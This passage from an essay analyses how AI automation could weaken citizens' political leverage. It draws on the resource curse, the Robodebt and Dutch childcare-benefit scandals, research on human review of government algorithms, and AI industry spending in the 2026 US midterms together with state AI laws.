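Oil-funded governments are the closest example of what happens when a state can pay its bills without most of its citizens' work. *The Intelligence Curse* takes its name from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in natural resources to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies.

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), by the political scientist Michael Ross, is the best-known test of the political side of this idea. Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil and mineral exports tended to be less democratic, after adjusting for income and other differences. He suggested that governments with oil money can keep people quiet with low taxes and generous spending, and afford more repression. He also suggested that their citizens are less likely to move into the kinds of work that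 helped people elsewhere to organise.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo reached the opposite conclusion in 2011. They objected that oil-rich countries may differ from others in ways unrelated to oil, so they followed each country over time, in some cases back to 1800, to see whether it became less democratic as its resource income grew. They found no general sign that it did, and some of their results suggested that countries became more democratic.

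Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the long period Haber and Menaldo studied hid a change in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then took over the industry and its revenue, and after that oil did seem to make a move to democracy less likely. This plausibly reconciles the two findings, though it means the evidence for a curse comes from only a few decades.

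If Andersen and Ross are right, much depends on who collects the money from AI. It now goes mainly to companies. Drago and Laine expect governments to rely increasingly on taxing those companies, and suggest watching the sources of public revenue for early signs of trouble. Taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

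The comparison with oil may also leave out a danger. A government that owns its oil fields has no outside owner to please. A government that lived on taxes from five AI companies would depend on those companies, which could threaten to move or to invest less. It would probably end up captured by them, rather than answering to nobody.

### What Norway and Oman show

Norway has become rich from oil and remained a democracy. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each resident. Drago and Laine credit the strong democracy and capable civil service that Norway had before it found oil. They also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, in which most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

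A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that the essay's comparison of Norway and Congo can't show that good institutions explain Norway's success, because the countries differ in too many other ways. Masi and Ricciuti's study partly answers this because it covers many countries. A bigger problem is that Norway still needs its people. Most of them work, and about 70% of the state's revenue comes from sources other than oil. Norway's success shows that a democracy can manage a windfall, but surviving without any need for its citizens' work is harder.

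Oman and Equatorial Guinea are a closer match, since both had long-serving autocrats and resource income of just over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. Deaths among young children in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose work Drago and Laine discuss, argue that rulers in Oman and most other Gulf monarchies built welfare states because they faced credible threats of revolt.

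Like Germany's socialists, Omanis got welfare without much say in government. Drago and Laine doubt that a ruler with advanced AI, who could spot most threats early, would provide even welfare. If they are right, countries would need democratic institutions in place before automation removes people's leverage.

### Pensioners, conscripts and shareholders

Pensioners are the most familiar example of people having political power without working. Andrea Campbell found in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that older Americans were once less active in politics than younger adults. As Social Security, the public pension, grew more generous, it gave them income, free time and a benefit to defend, and they became unusually active. Proposals to cut it in the 1980s prompted a surge of letters to Congress.

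The political power of American pensioners is strong evidence against the idea that people who live on public money must become powerless. But workers fund these pensioners' benefits and are also their allies, because they hope to retire too. If nobody's work were worth much, pensioners would lose these allies and might face only the companies paying the taxes.

Institutions can also outlast the needs that produced them. The United States ended its military draft in 1973 and Germany suspended its own in 2011, but neither took the vote away from the young men it no longer called up. If states extended the vote partly to raise armies, the vote easily outlasted that reason, though both countries still needed those men as workers and taxpayers.

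Acemoglu and Robinson's model can't be used to tell whether people would keep the vote if every reason for it disappeared at once, because it assumes that elites can't take the vote back. They argue that excluding people becomes harder once political parties have formed. But their own historical account includes an exception. France gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848, then took it away from 2.8 million of them two years later.

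Boix is more optimistic about rich countries. Like Przeworski, he finds that rich democracies have survived. None of the 69 breakdowns he counts between 1800 and 2007 happened in a country with an income above $10,000 per head. He also expects competition for votes to push politicians to help people whom automation has hurt, as long as the owners of AI haven't captured those politicians. Both points are reassuring about the near future, but every rich democracy in his data depended on its people's work, so we can't tell from his data whether wealth alone would be enough to sustain democracy.

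Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought who studies the concentration of power, told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi that she doesn't expect countries such as the United States to abolish voting, but that elections might decide little. In her example, nobody has a job, and candidates compete by offering larger payments. Voters have real influence over their income but very little over anything else, because a small group of rich people settles foreign policy and investment, and AI systems made by large technology companies influence who gets to stand.

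One response is Boix's proposal to give each person some capital at birth, paid for by a tax on robots. Owners could spend the returns as adults but never sell the capital. This income would be more secure than wages in an automated economy, but it would give people leverage only if the government couldn't easily stop it. Kulveit and colleagues' warning about dependence applies to any payment the state controls.

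Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, cut it by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the next year. Walker dropped his re-election campaign in 2018, and the winner had promised to restore the full payment. Voters could therefore make the cut politically damaging, but they didn't get the old formula back. If people owned shares outright, with votes at company meetings, the shares would be harder to take away and would give them some say over operators as well as an income.

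### Where automation stands

Drago and Laine's argument is about AI that can replace nearly all human work, which doesn't exist in late 2026. In January, LMU Munich's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026) described AI's effect on the job market as still limited. AI agents have improved greatly since then and can now complete many software tasks that would take a skilled person a day, but no country is close to running its economy, army or public services without people.

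*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technical progress. Recent progress makes that assumption more reasonable than it once seemed, but companies have to reorganise and laws have to change before capable machines can replace people. Hadshar herself said in December 2025 that she wouldn't be very worried about an extreme concentration of power if AI stopped improving.

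Long-run figures on pay don't show that workers are becoming unnecessary either. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of American national income at around 60% for more than a century, while Boix reports a fall from about 64% in the decades after the Second World War to 58% from the mid-1980s. On either account, more than half of income went to workers. But these figures predate today's AI systems, and workers' leverage can fall while pay and employment hold steady, as it did at the delivery company. A better early sign of lost leverage might be how often employers keep operating during strikes.

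### Effects on politics so far

People may react to the prospect of replacement long before it happens. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) uses a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. Respondents tended to think that AI destroys more jobs than it creates. Those who thought so were less satisfied with democracy and less engaged in the politics of technology, after adjustment for their politics, background and attitudes to technology.

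Granulo and colleagues tested whether the belief causes the attitudes in experiments with 1,202 people in the United Kingdom and 1,200 in the United States. Some people read that AI would replace human work, and others read that it would create new jobs. Those who read about replacement reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and less willingness to take part in politics about the future of AI.

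The experiments compared a gloomy scenario with a hopeful one, so part of the gap may come from the hopeful one making people more positive. They also measured what people said they would do, not what they did. According to AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*, the research didn't examine why the belief has this effect.

These results suggest that citizens who expect to become unnecessary may stop using the leverage they still have. They don't test whether governments ignore people they no longer need, which is a separate danger. Expecting to become unnecessary can also lead citizens to make demands. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* finds that 37.5% of respondents expect AI to harm workers and consumers while benefiting companies, and that people with this view are more inclined to support taxing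 and regulating AI.

Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig (2021) found that people more exposed to automation by industrial robots were more likely to support the radical right in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They estimated each person's exposure from the jobs that person would probably have held before robots spread, how easily machines could do those jobs, and how quickly the country adopted robots. They did not use people's current jobs because robots may already have pushed some people into other work.

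Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen found a similar pattern in the 2016 American presidential election, in which Donald Trump gained more support in areas more exposed to robots. They calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania if exposure to robots had not risen in the years just before the election. Those states were so close that a small effect could have changed the result, but so could many other factors.

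Workers who lost out to robots evidently kept enough electoral power to help change who governed, but it is less clear that they gained any control over automation. Radical-right parties campaigned mainly on immigration and national identity. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* finds that people who expect AI to replace workers also tend to favour limits on immigration. Voters may punish a government for their troubles, as they have for droughts and shark attacks, without making it deal with the cause.

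AI may have different political effects from robots. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that western Europeans in jobs more exposed to AI are less supportive of redistribution, the left and the populist right, and more supportive of the mainstream right. It suggests this is because these workers expect AI to raise their pay. If they are wrong, they will have given redistribution less support during the years when they had the most power to demand it.

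### What elections and workplaces would lose

In the elections-based account, the danger is that votes would still choose governments but restrain them less. Przeworski argues that losers accept defeat partly because winners have reason to leave them a share, and that reason weakens if the losers can neither fight nor stop work. Operators may also have more to offer officials. In the earlier example, an active tenants' union made the mayor turn down any offer worth less than 15. A contractor that saved enough on wages to offer 20 could again get the mayor to accept, even if the tenants were just as watchful.

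Wealthy donors were displacing organised labour in American politics before today's AI existed. Boix reports that the richest 0.01% of households supplied 10% to 15% of contributions to federal campaigns until the early 1990s and 40% in 2012. Trade unions had once given about as much as these households, but by 2012 they gave a quarter as much.

Cole and Pateman expected people to learn democratic skills by helping to manage their workplaces, but automation could leave fewer people with a workplace to learn in. A works council in a company with few workers would train few people. Those without jobs would have more time for juries, tenants' boards and town meetings, which could teach many of the same skills. But a works council can also threaten to stop work, whereas a tenants' board has only the powers the law gives it.

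*AI's economic peril to democracy* (Bell and Korinek, 2024) recommends stronger unions, a say for workers in how employers use technology, and participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend part of a public budget. Unions and workers' rights over technology are much easier to win while employers still need their staff. The poor households in Acemoglu and Robinson's model also had power only for a while, so they did better to demand the vote than a single payment.

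The housing clerks could have used the same reasoning before the contractor's system arrived. In exchange for helping to install it, they could have demanded a law giving tenants access to its records and the right to an independent review. Unlike a pay rise, which would have ended with the clerks' jobs, the law would have kept protecting tenants after the city stopped needing the clerks.

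## Who noticed and stopped failures in automated welfare

Australia and the Netherlands both automated parts of their welfare systems and then wrongly demanded money back from large numbers of people. Official inquiries later reconstructed what happened from emails, memos and sworn evidence, so we can see who noticed the harm, who judged it correctly, who organised and who finally made the government stop.

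Australia's Robodebt and the Dutch tax office used simple automation, not modern AI. Robodebt's calculations were mostly division. The Dutch model learned from past applications, but it only selected applications for staff to check, and people had chosen the rule that ruined families. Neither affair was capture in the usual sense, because no narrow group pocketed the money.

### Robodebt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Robodebt, which began in 2015, took the yearly pay that employers had reported to the tax office and spread it evenly across the fortnights. A student who earned $1,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then claimed benefits for the other 13 and truthfully declared no income, would appear to have earned $500 in all 26. Under a simplified rule that cuts benefits by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight, the system would calculate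 an overpayment of $200 for each fortnight on benefits and bill the student $2,600. It could also add a 10% penalty.

The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, had compared its records with tax data for years. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year before the new system (overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times, *Report*, 2023). They read the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. By late 2016 the new system was sending 20,000 notifications a week, and the people who received them had to prove them wrong, sometimes with payslips five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months.

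Officials saw the problem before the Robodebt scheme existed. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, advised that debts calculated by averaging income might not comply with it. Human Services' own analysis that year found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff calculated manually, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) recounts that an assistant director worried that nobody had tested the idea with lawyers or outside groups. The proposal that reached cabinet in March 2015 didn't mention averaging and stated that the way income was assessed would not change.

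Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, began raising concerns with her supervisor in early 2016. A year later she wrote to the head of the department. The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt saga shows need for frank and fearless public service* quotes her warning: "We should not be the ones stealing from our customers." The Canberra Times reports that she retired in mid-2017, with her warnings unheeded. Her union wrote to ministers and executives but got little meaningful response.

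The people who received the letters made the problem public. By January 2017 the media were full of reports of demonstrably wrong debts, and the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organisations, had sent the minister, Alan Tudge, a list of the scheme's main flaws. Volunteers ran the #NotMyDebt campaign, which Power to Persuade's *Governments of Australia, consider this your debt notice* calls highly effective. Tudge fixed some practical faults. He also used benefit recipients' information in the media to discourage criticism, which the commission called an abuse of power.

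Within months of the full launch, people had noticed the fault, judged it correctly and organised, but nobody could yet make the government stop. The national ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry in January 2017. Officials at Social Services first withheld the 2014 legal advice, then handed it over with a false explanation. The ombudsman couldn't check the officials' answers and concluded that the system's rules matched the law. Ministers cited the ombudsman's report for years to defend the scheme against critics.

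Some people also appealed to a tribunal and won. In March 2017 one tribunal member ruled that averaging was not enough evidence to prove a debt. Human Services didn't appeal the ruling, but corrected individual cases as the tribunal directed and kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal didn't publish these first-level decisions, so the next person to appeal had to make their case without them. With a chatbot's help, many more people might have won their appeals without ending the scheme.

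The practice ended because two clients of Victoria Legal Aid, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, challenged it in the Federal Court in 2019. Government lawyers advised in March that averaging could not establish Masterton's debt. Human Services then recalculated the debt at zero, hoping to end the case before a judge ruled on averaging. But it also sought an opinion from the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, who advised in September that averaging alone could not support a debt. The minister announced the end of the practice on 19 November, and Amato's case finished soon afterwards with a court declaration in her favour.

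A class action began on the day of the announcement. The following year the government agreed to refund $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancel $1.75 billion of debts. The government had expected the scheme to save $4.8 billion, but it cost $565 million more than it saved. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further $475 million to settle claims that drew on the royal commission's evidence.

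Individuals faced lighter consequences. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues in 2015 and the other by misleading the ombudsman. It cleared four other people, including Scott Morrison, who had taken the proposal to cabinet as social services minister. It referred no one for prosecution, partly because criminal courts could not use key admissions made during its investigation.

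### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

From 2005 the Dutch tax office paid parents an allowance towards childcare. The government rejected advice to add a hardship clause, arguing that the office had to work like a machine and that exceptions would jam it. The office then adopted an approach that *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry, calls "all or nothing". In an invented example, a parent who received €9,000 but failed to pay €300 of her own share of the fees might have to return all €9,000. If the office suspected bad faith or gross negligence, it would refuse her a personal repayment plan, and she would have to repay €375 a month for two years.

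The law did not require this. The government's legal adviser had said in 2009 that the office could reduce an allowance in proportion to the error. The office chose the strict reading, and the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted it. Officials then treated the court's rulings as a reason they couldn't be more lenient.

In the allowance's early years, the tax office was already stopping payments to whole groups of parents when it suspected fraud at their childcare provider. It became stricter in 2013, after the media exposed a Bulgarian gang that had claimed Dutch benefits using false addresses. The office set up an anti-fraud team, whose investigations led it to stop payments to more groups of parents. Managers spoke of an "80/20" approach, which assumed that four in five parents in such a group were in the wrong, but the inquiry found no figures to support the ratio.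 In 2020 the data protection authority found that the office's risk model had used applicants' nationality in a discriminatory way.

Dutch parents noticed first, because their childcare benefit stopped. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that tens of thousands were wrongly accused of fraud. Victims wrote to the social affairs minister, Lodewijk Asscher, in 2013 and 2014. His officials had already told him that full repayment was a very severe penalty for parents whom childcare providers had misled about the rules. In late 2014 tax officials proposed reclaiming only the parents' unpaid contribution, but officials at Asscher's ministry didn't want to change the policy.

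In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal specialist at the Dutch tax office, wrote a memo arguing that the office had wronged one group of parents and should compensate them. Her managers didn't report it to the responsible minister. In August the country's ombudsman criticised the treatment of the same group, and the government handled it as an isolated case.

Outsiders exposed the failures in the Dutch childcare benefits system. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose husband ran a childminding agency used by affected parents, had been fighting the tax office since 2014. Reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws pursued the story, as did two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt of the governing Christian Democrats and Renske Leijten of the opposition Socialists. In October 2019 the Council of State abandoned the "all or nothing" approach, and in November parliament pressed the government into suspending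 forced collection. The parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned over the affair the next month (DutchNews, 2023).

The inquiry also blamed parliament for passing inflexible laws and the courts for failing to protect individuals. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) ("blind to people and justice"), the report of a second inquiry into how the affair could have happened, found that politicians and the press had whipped up alarm about fraud. NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024) adds that digitisation and budget cuts had left people fewer places to get help with the forms, while the penalties for mistakes grew.

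### SyRI

SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, combined records from several Dutch agencies on matters such as work, housing, debts and benefits to list people whom investigators might want to check for fraud. The authorities used it in a handful of poor neighbourhoods. The law didn't require them to tell people they were on the list, so a person on it might never find out, whereas a parent knows when an allowance stops.

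Specialists therefore had to notice the problems. The Council of State, which advises on draft laws, warned in 2014 that it could hardly think of any personal data the proposed rules didn't cover, but the government went ahead. Privacy and civil-rights organisations sued the state in 2018, and FNV, the largest Dutch trade union federation, joined them. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI breached the right to private life, because nobody outside could verify how the system worked. The state had refused to disclose the risk model, so the judges couldn't establish whether it followed fixed rules, as the state maintained, or learned from data.

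The organisations that challenged SyRI won without showing that it had harmed any particular person, because Dutch law lets an association or foundation sue over the interests it exists to protect. Masterton had sued over her own debt, so the Australian government could avoid a ruling by cancelling the debt. The Dutch state could not do the same because the organisations' case did not depend on an individual debt.

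### What voters did

| Election | What the public knew | Result for the government |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, May 2019 | Many complaints, but not the government's legal advice | Re-elected with 77 of 151 seats |
| Australia, May 2022 | Averaging was unlawful, and refunds were under way | Lost office, with 58 seats |
| Netherlands, March 2021 | The inquiry's findings and the cabinet's resignation | The four governing parties went from 76 to 78 of 150 seats |

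Australians voted in 2019 without the most important facts. Social Services had held a law firm's draft advice against averaging since August 2018, and Human Services received similar advice about seven weeks before the vote. In March, Human Services also persuaded the ombudsman to remove a section about legality from a new report. Officials thus kept the chance of exposure low, a term in the earlier formula for the price of an official.

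Voters can't have ended Robodebt at the 2022 election, because the scheme had already been over for two years. They also had many other reasons to remove Morrison's government, including living costs and climate policy. But that government had refused to hold a royal commission. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* notes that Labor had promised one, so the change of government led to the inquiry that revealed who had known what.

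The Dutch result is harder for the elections-based account to explain. Voters knew a great deal about the scandal, yet Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party gained a seat, and he returned to office with the same four parties. The Socialists, whose MP had helped expose the affair, fell from 14 seats to 9. The election was held during the pandemic, and nobody can say how well Rutte would have done without the scandal. Labour was also a poor choice for a protest vote, because Asscher had led it until January. Some voters did reward those who had investigated, giving Omtzigt more than 340,000 personal votes. His new party won 20 seats in 2023 and lost them all two years later.

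Electoral competition also helped cause both affairs, because politicians expected toughness on benefit fraud to be popular. The royal commission called hostility to welfare "easy populism, useful for campaign purposes". Fear of bad publicity then gave officials a reason to hide what had gone wrong. If voters punish exposed failures more severely but failures remain easy to hide, officials may try harder to hide them.

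Omtzigt and Leijten could question ministers because they held seats in parliament, and parliament could take evidence under oath. On this evidence, elections helped mainly by giving rivals and critics the power to investigate between votes, rather than by making ministers fear defeat.

### Officials who know the work

Bovens, who holds that accountability requires someone who can question an official, had described the change in officials' work with Stavros Zouridis two decades earlier. Their *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002) examined Dutch student grants and traffic fines, where front-line staff used to apply the rules case by case. As computers took over, discretion moved to the people who designed the systems and turned the law into code.

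Under Australia's old method, a compliance officer had to find evidence before raising a debt, so an officer could stop an incorrect debt by refusing to guess. Under Robodebt, the system created the debt if a person didn't reply, and in the 2015 trial about 60% of people didn't. Taylor still knew how to establish what someone had earned, but she lost her leverage, like the clerks on the housing list, because the department no longer needed her to do it.

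Human review had also limited the damage by being slow. If 100 officers had shared the 20,000 weekly notifications, each would have had 12 minutes per case in a 40-hour week, far too little time to contact an employer. When the online system failed, the department brought in large numbers of temporary and agency workers. Some staff told the commission they felt at risk of giving people wrong advice. Workers on short contracts are probably also less able to object.

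However, knowledgeable officials do not always prevent failures. Dutch case workers checked parents' papers by hand, but so suspiciously that the parents had little chance of passing. In Australia, a lawyer who had helped write the 2014 advice against averaging wrote advice supporting it in 2017, and the commission found that pressure from a colleague had influenced her. The staff who did warn had expertise but no protected way to take their warnings past their managers.

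### Whether people correct the machine

A common remedy is to require a person to check what an algorithm recommends. Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people mostly can't do the checking these policies require. They may accept wrong recommendations, a tendency known as automation bias, or override correct ones. The requirement then makes a poor system look safe and lets its designers shift blame to the person meant to catch its errors. The problem gets worse over time if, as Bainbridge warned, operators get too little practice to keep their skills.

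In 2017 Tudge added a manual step to Robodebt that staff had to complete before they could use averaging to calculate a debt. The department still used averaging in more than half of the debts it raised over the following years, and those averaged debts were as unlawful as before. Checking each case did not correct the faulty rule, because the checkers were instructed to apply it.

Experimental evidence is more mixed. In 2023 Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three Dutch experiments, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, and found that people followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than a human expert's. Members of the public in one experiment were more likely to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The civil servants were not, and the researchers suggest that the childcare affair, then fresh in the news,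 had made them more careful.

In an experiment reported by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in 2025, 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany making hiring or lending decisions followed advice from a discriminatory AI system as often as advice from a fair one. This is strong evidence against relying on an individual reviewer to spot bias, which shows up only across many cases. But Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues (2025) found that American judges generally made more accurate bail decisions, with or without a risk score, than the score alone would have produced. This suggests that human judgement can still improve decisions when the person knows the work and has real authority to disagree.

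Green would instead require agencies, before they use an algorithm, to show that it suits the decision and that the proposed human checks work in tests, and then to submit the plan to public review. Human Services could hardly have met these requirements, given what its own analysis of averaged debts had found in 2014.

### What the records made possible

One advantage of automation over human discretion is that a system applies its rule the same way each time and can record that it did so. Robodebt's uniformity made its harm enormous but also easier to undo. Once the Solicitor-General rejected averaging, the same reasoning covered hundreds of thousands of debts, and the department could find the people who had paid them. If 500 officers had each guessed at people's earnings in their own way, no single legal opinion could have settled so many cases.

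In the Dutch affair, investigators could establish that the agency's risk model used nationality. They had more trouble reconstructing how its officials had decided which parents had acted in bad faith, often because no second official had reviewed the decisions and the ministries kept poor records. Compensation then took years because officials had to examine families' cases one at a time.

Records help only if people outside the agency can obtain them and act on them. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) argues that most explanations of public AI systems are too technical for the people affected and give them no way to change anything. The Robodebt royal commission recommended that agencies release their algorithms and business rules for independent experts to examine, and that a public body audit automated decisions. Either measure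 would have spared the scheme's critics years of argument about how it worked.

### Which abilities mattered

Technical understanding was the least scarce of the things needed to stop the scheme. Anyone who has had a casual job can see why dividing a year's pay by 26 gives the wrong fortnightly income, and front-line staff, welfare groups, lawyers and tribunal members all saw it. More public knowledge of AI would have changed little, because the people who could have stopped the scheme either already knew or preferred not to ask.

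Time mattered more. Recipients had to find old payslips while looking for work or coping with illness, and some paid money they didn't owe because they couldn't face the process. The people who got results could work on one problem for years, usually because it was their job. González Pérez needed about five years, even with legal training and a family stake in the outcome.

Organisation kept both affairs in public view, and in the Netherlands it connected parents, reporters and members of parliament who each held part of the evidence. It also determined who could go to court. Hundreds of thousands of people had the same legal right to sue as Masterton and Amato, but that right is of little use to someone who can't afford a lawyer. Masterton and Amato both had the support of a publicly funded legal service. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme therefore asked the government to consider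 this public-interest work when it next set legal aid funding.

Legal standing, backed by an organisation with lawyers, did the most to end Robodebt and SyRI. In the childcare affair, pressure from parliament and the press mattered at least as much, since the courts had ruled against parents for years. These cases only partly support the self-management account. Collective action was essential, but most of it came from professionals and established organisations, and few of the people affected had practised it by running anything themselves.

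Far fewer people might understand what is wrong with a modern AI system, because its faults may take more than a sentence to explain, unlike averaging. The SyRI ruling offers a way around part of this problem. The organisations persuaded the court that the state couldn't use such a system on people while keeping its workings secret, so they didn't have to explain what was wrong with the risk model, which they never saw.

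## Resisting capture of AI policy: elections and participatory bodies compared

Companies that build AI can influence who writes the rules they must follow. They spent heavily on American elections in 2026, which makes that year's midterms a good test of the elections-based account. The self-management account has been tested on a smaller scale, in citizens' panels, workplaces and online consultations.

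### Money on both sides

Much of the industry's money went through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as they don't coordinate with the candidates they support. Two super PAC networks focused on AI. Leading the Future wants light national rules in place of state laws. Its main funders are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter rules and opposes attempts to stop states from making their own. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Anthropic supplied half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action, a group affiliated with Public First.

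These are the results in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million (its own figure) |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates who won | 41 | 10 |

Leading the Future's candidates won more often, but many of them were running in safe seats, so their wins don't show that its money worked. Both networks also spent mainly on primaries, in which each party chooses its candidates. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), citing an analysis by The Intercept, puts their primary spending at $50.7 million by late October. Only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election.

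The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law and ran in a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and groups that favour regulation spent $19 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who promised to pursue the same AI rules. Lasher was already the favourite and had $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg, so AI money may not have decided the race.

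AI companies also backed opposing sides in Illinois. According to AP's *Cryptocurrency and AI industries tested their influence in Illinois* (2026), an affiliate of Leading the Future spent more than $1 million to help Jesse Jackson Jr. in a House primary, and a committee that Anthropic funds spent about $1 million against him. But both committees opposed progressive candidates who wanted heavier regulation and higher taxes on the rich, so rivalry between companies protects the public only on questions where the companies disagree.

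The industry's other giving was less balanced. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million and Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, in both cases mostly to Republicans. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, spent more than $445 million. These donors had interests besides AI, and some of the money passed through Leading the Future, so the sums can't simply be added.

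### What the money could buy

Voters would have learned little about AI from the advertising. AP found that the Illinois ads only occasionally mentioned the industries paying for them and mostly promised to fight President Trump. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the spending was partly meant to show other politicians what might happen if they supported or opposed regulation.

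In the earlier formula for the price of an official, campaign help differs from a bribe because it restores some of the re-election chances that voters take away. With *V* at 100, *q* at 0.5 and *r* at 0.3, the mayor turned down offers worth up to 15. If the contractor's allies can raise the mayor's chance of re-election by 0.1, that limit drops to 5. If they can raise it by 0.15, the mayor has no electoral reason to refuse any offer.

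By November, though, AI money may have become a liability for some candidates. Committees linked to Leading the Future spent more than $4 million to help Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, but she lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. In Florida the network spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship and came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose.

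Public concern about AI had also grown. In June, Rogelberg reported a survey in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since people asked about a single issue tend to call it important. Democrats won both houses of Congress, but voters had many other reasons to turn against the president's party.

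Leading the Future lost a planned second donation of $25 million after the Manhattan primary, when Brockman dropped it amid strong objections from OpenAI's staff. Their objections mattered because OpenAI needs its employees, and few citizens have that kind of leverage over an operator.

### What became law

Public demand for rules has produced laws in several states, often in diluted form, but not yet in Congress.

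New York's RAISE Act, which Bores co-wrote, is the best-documented case. San Francisco Public Press reports that 84% of New Yorkers supported it in polls and that 73 of the 79 letters sent to legislators were in favor. The legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators rewrite it to resemble California's weaker law, which had lost its outside audits and larger fines after industry lobbying.

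The rewrite cut the fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and removed a ban on releasing potentially unsafe models. The original text required companies to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) even if no one had yet been harmed, but the final version generally requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury. Legislators kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting, compared with 15 days in California. Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

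Illinois then passed a stronger law, with support from nearly all its legislators. The law made Illinois the first state to require the largest developers to have annual outside audits. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic supported the bill, while TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected to the audits. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* notes that the audits don't begin until January 2028. The delay gives opponents time to change the law or have Congress override it.

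Colorado's 2024 law is closest to the housing case because it covered AI used in important decisions about housing, jobs, education and health care. In May 2026 the legislature removed most of what would have helped the people on the list. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, reports that companies no longer have to prevent their systems from discriminating or assess the systems' effects. People can still ask for human review in some cases, but they can't sue. xAI had challenged the original law in court, and the federal Justice Department had joined its side. That pressure can't be the whole explanation, because the governor had already invited changes when he signed the law in 2024, according to LexBlog.

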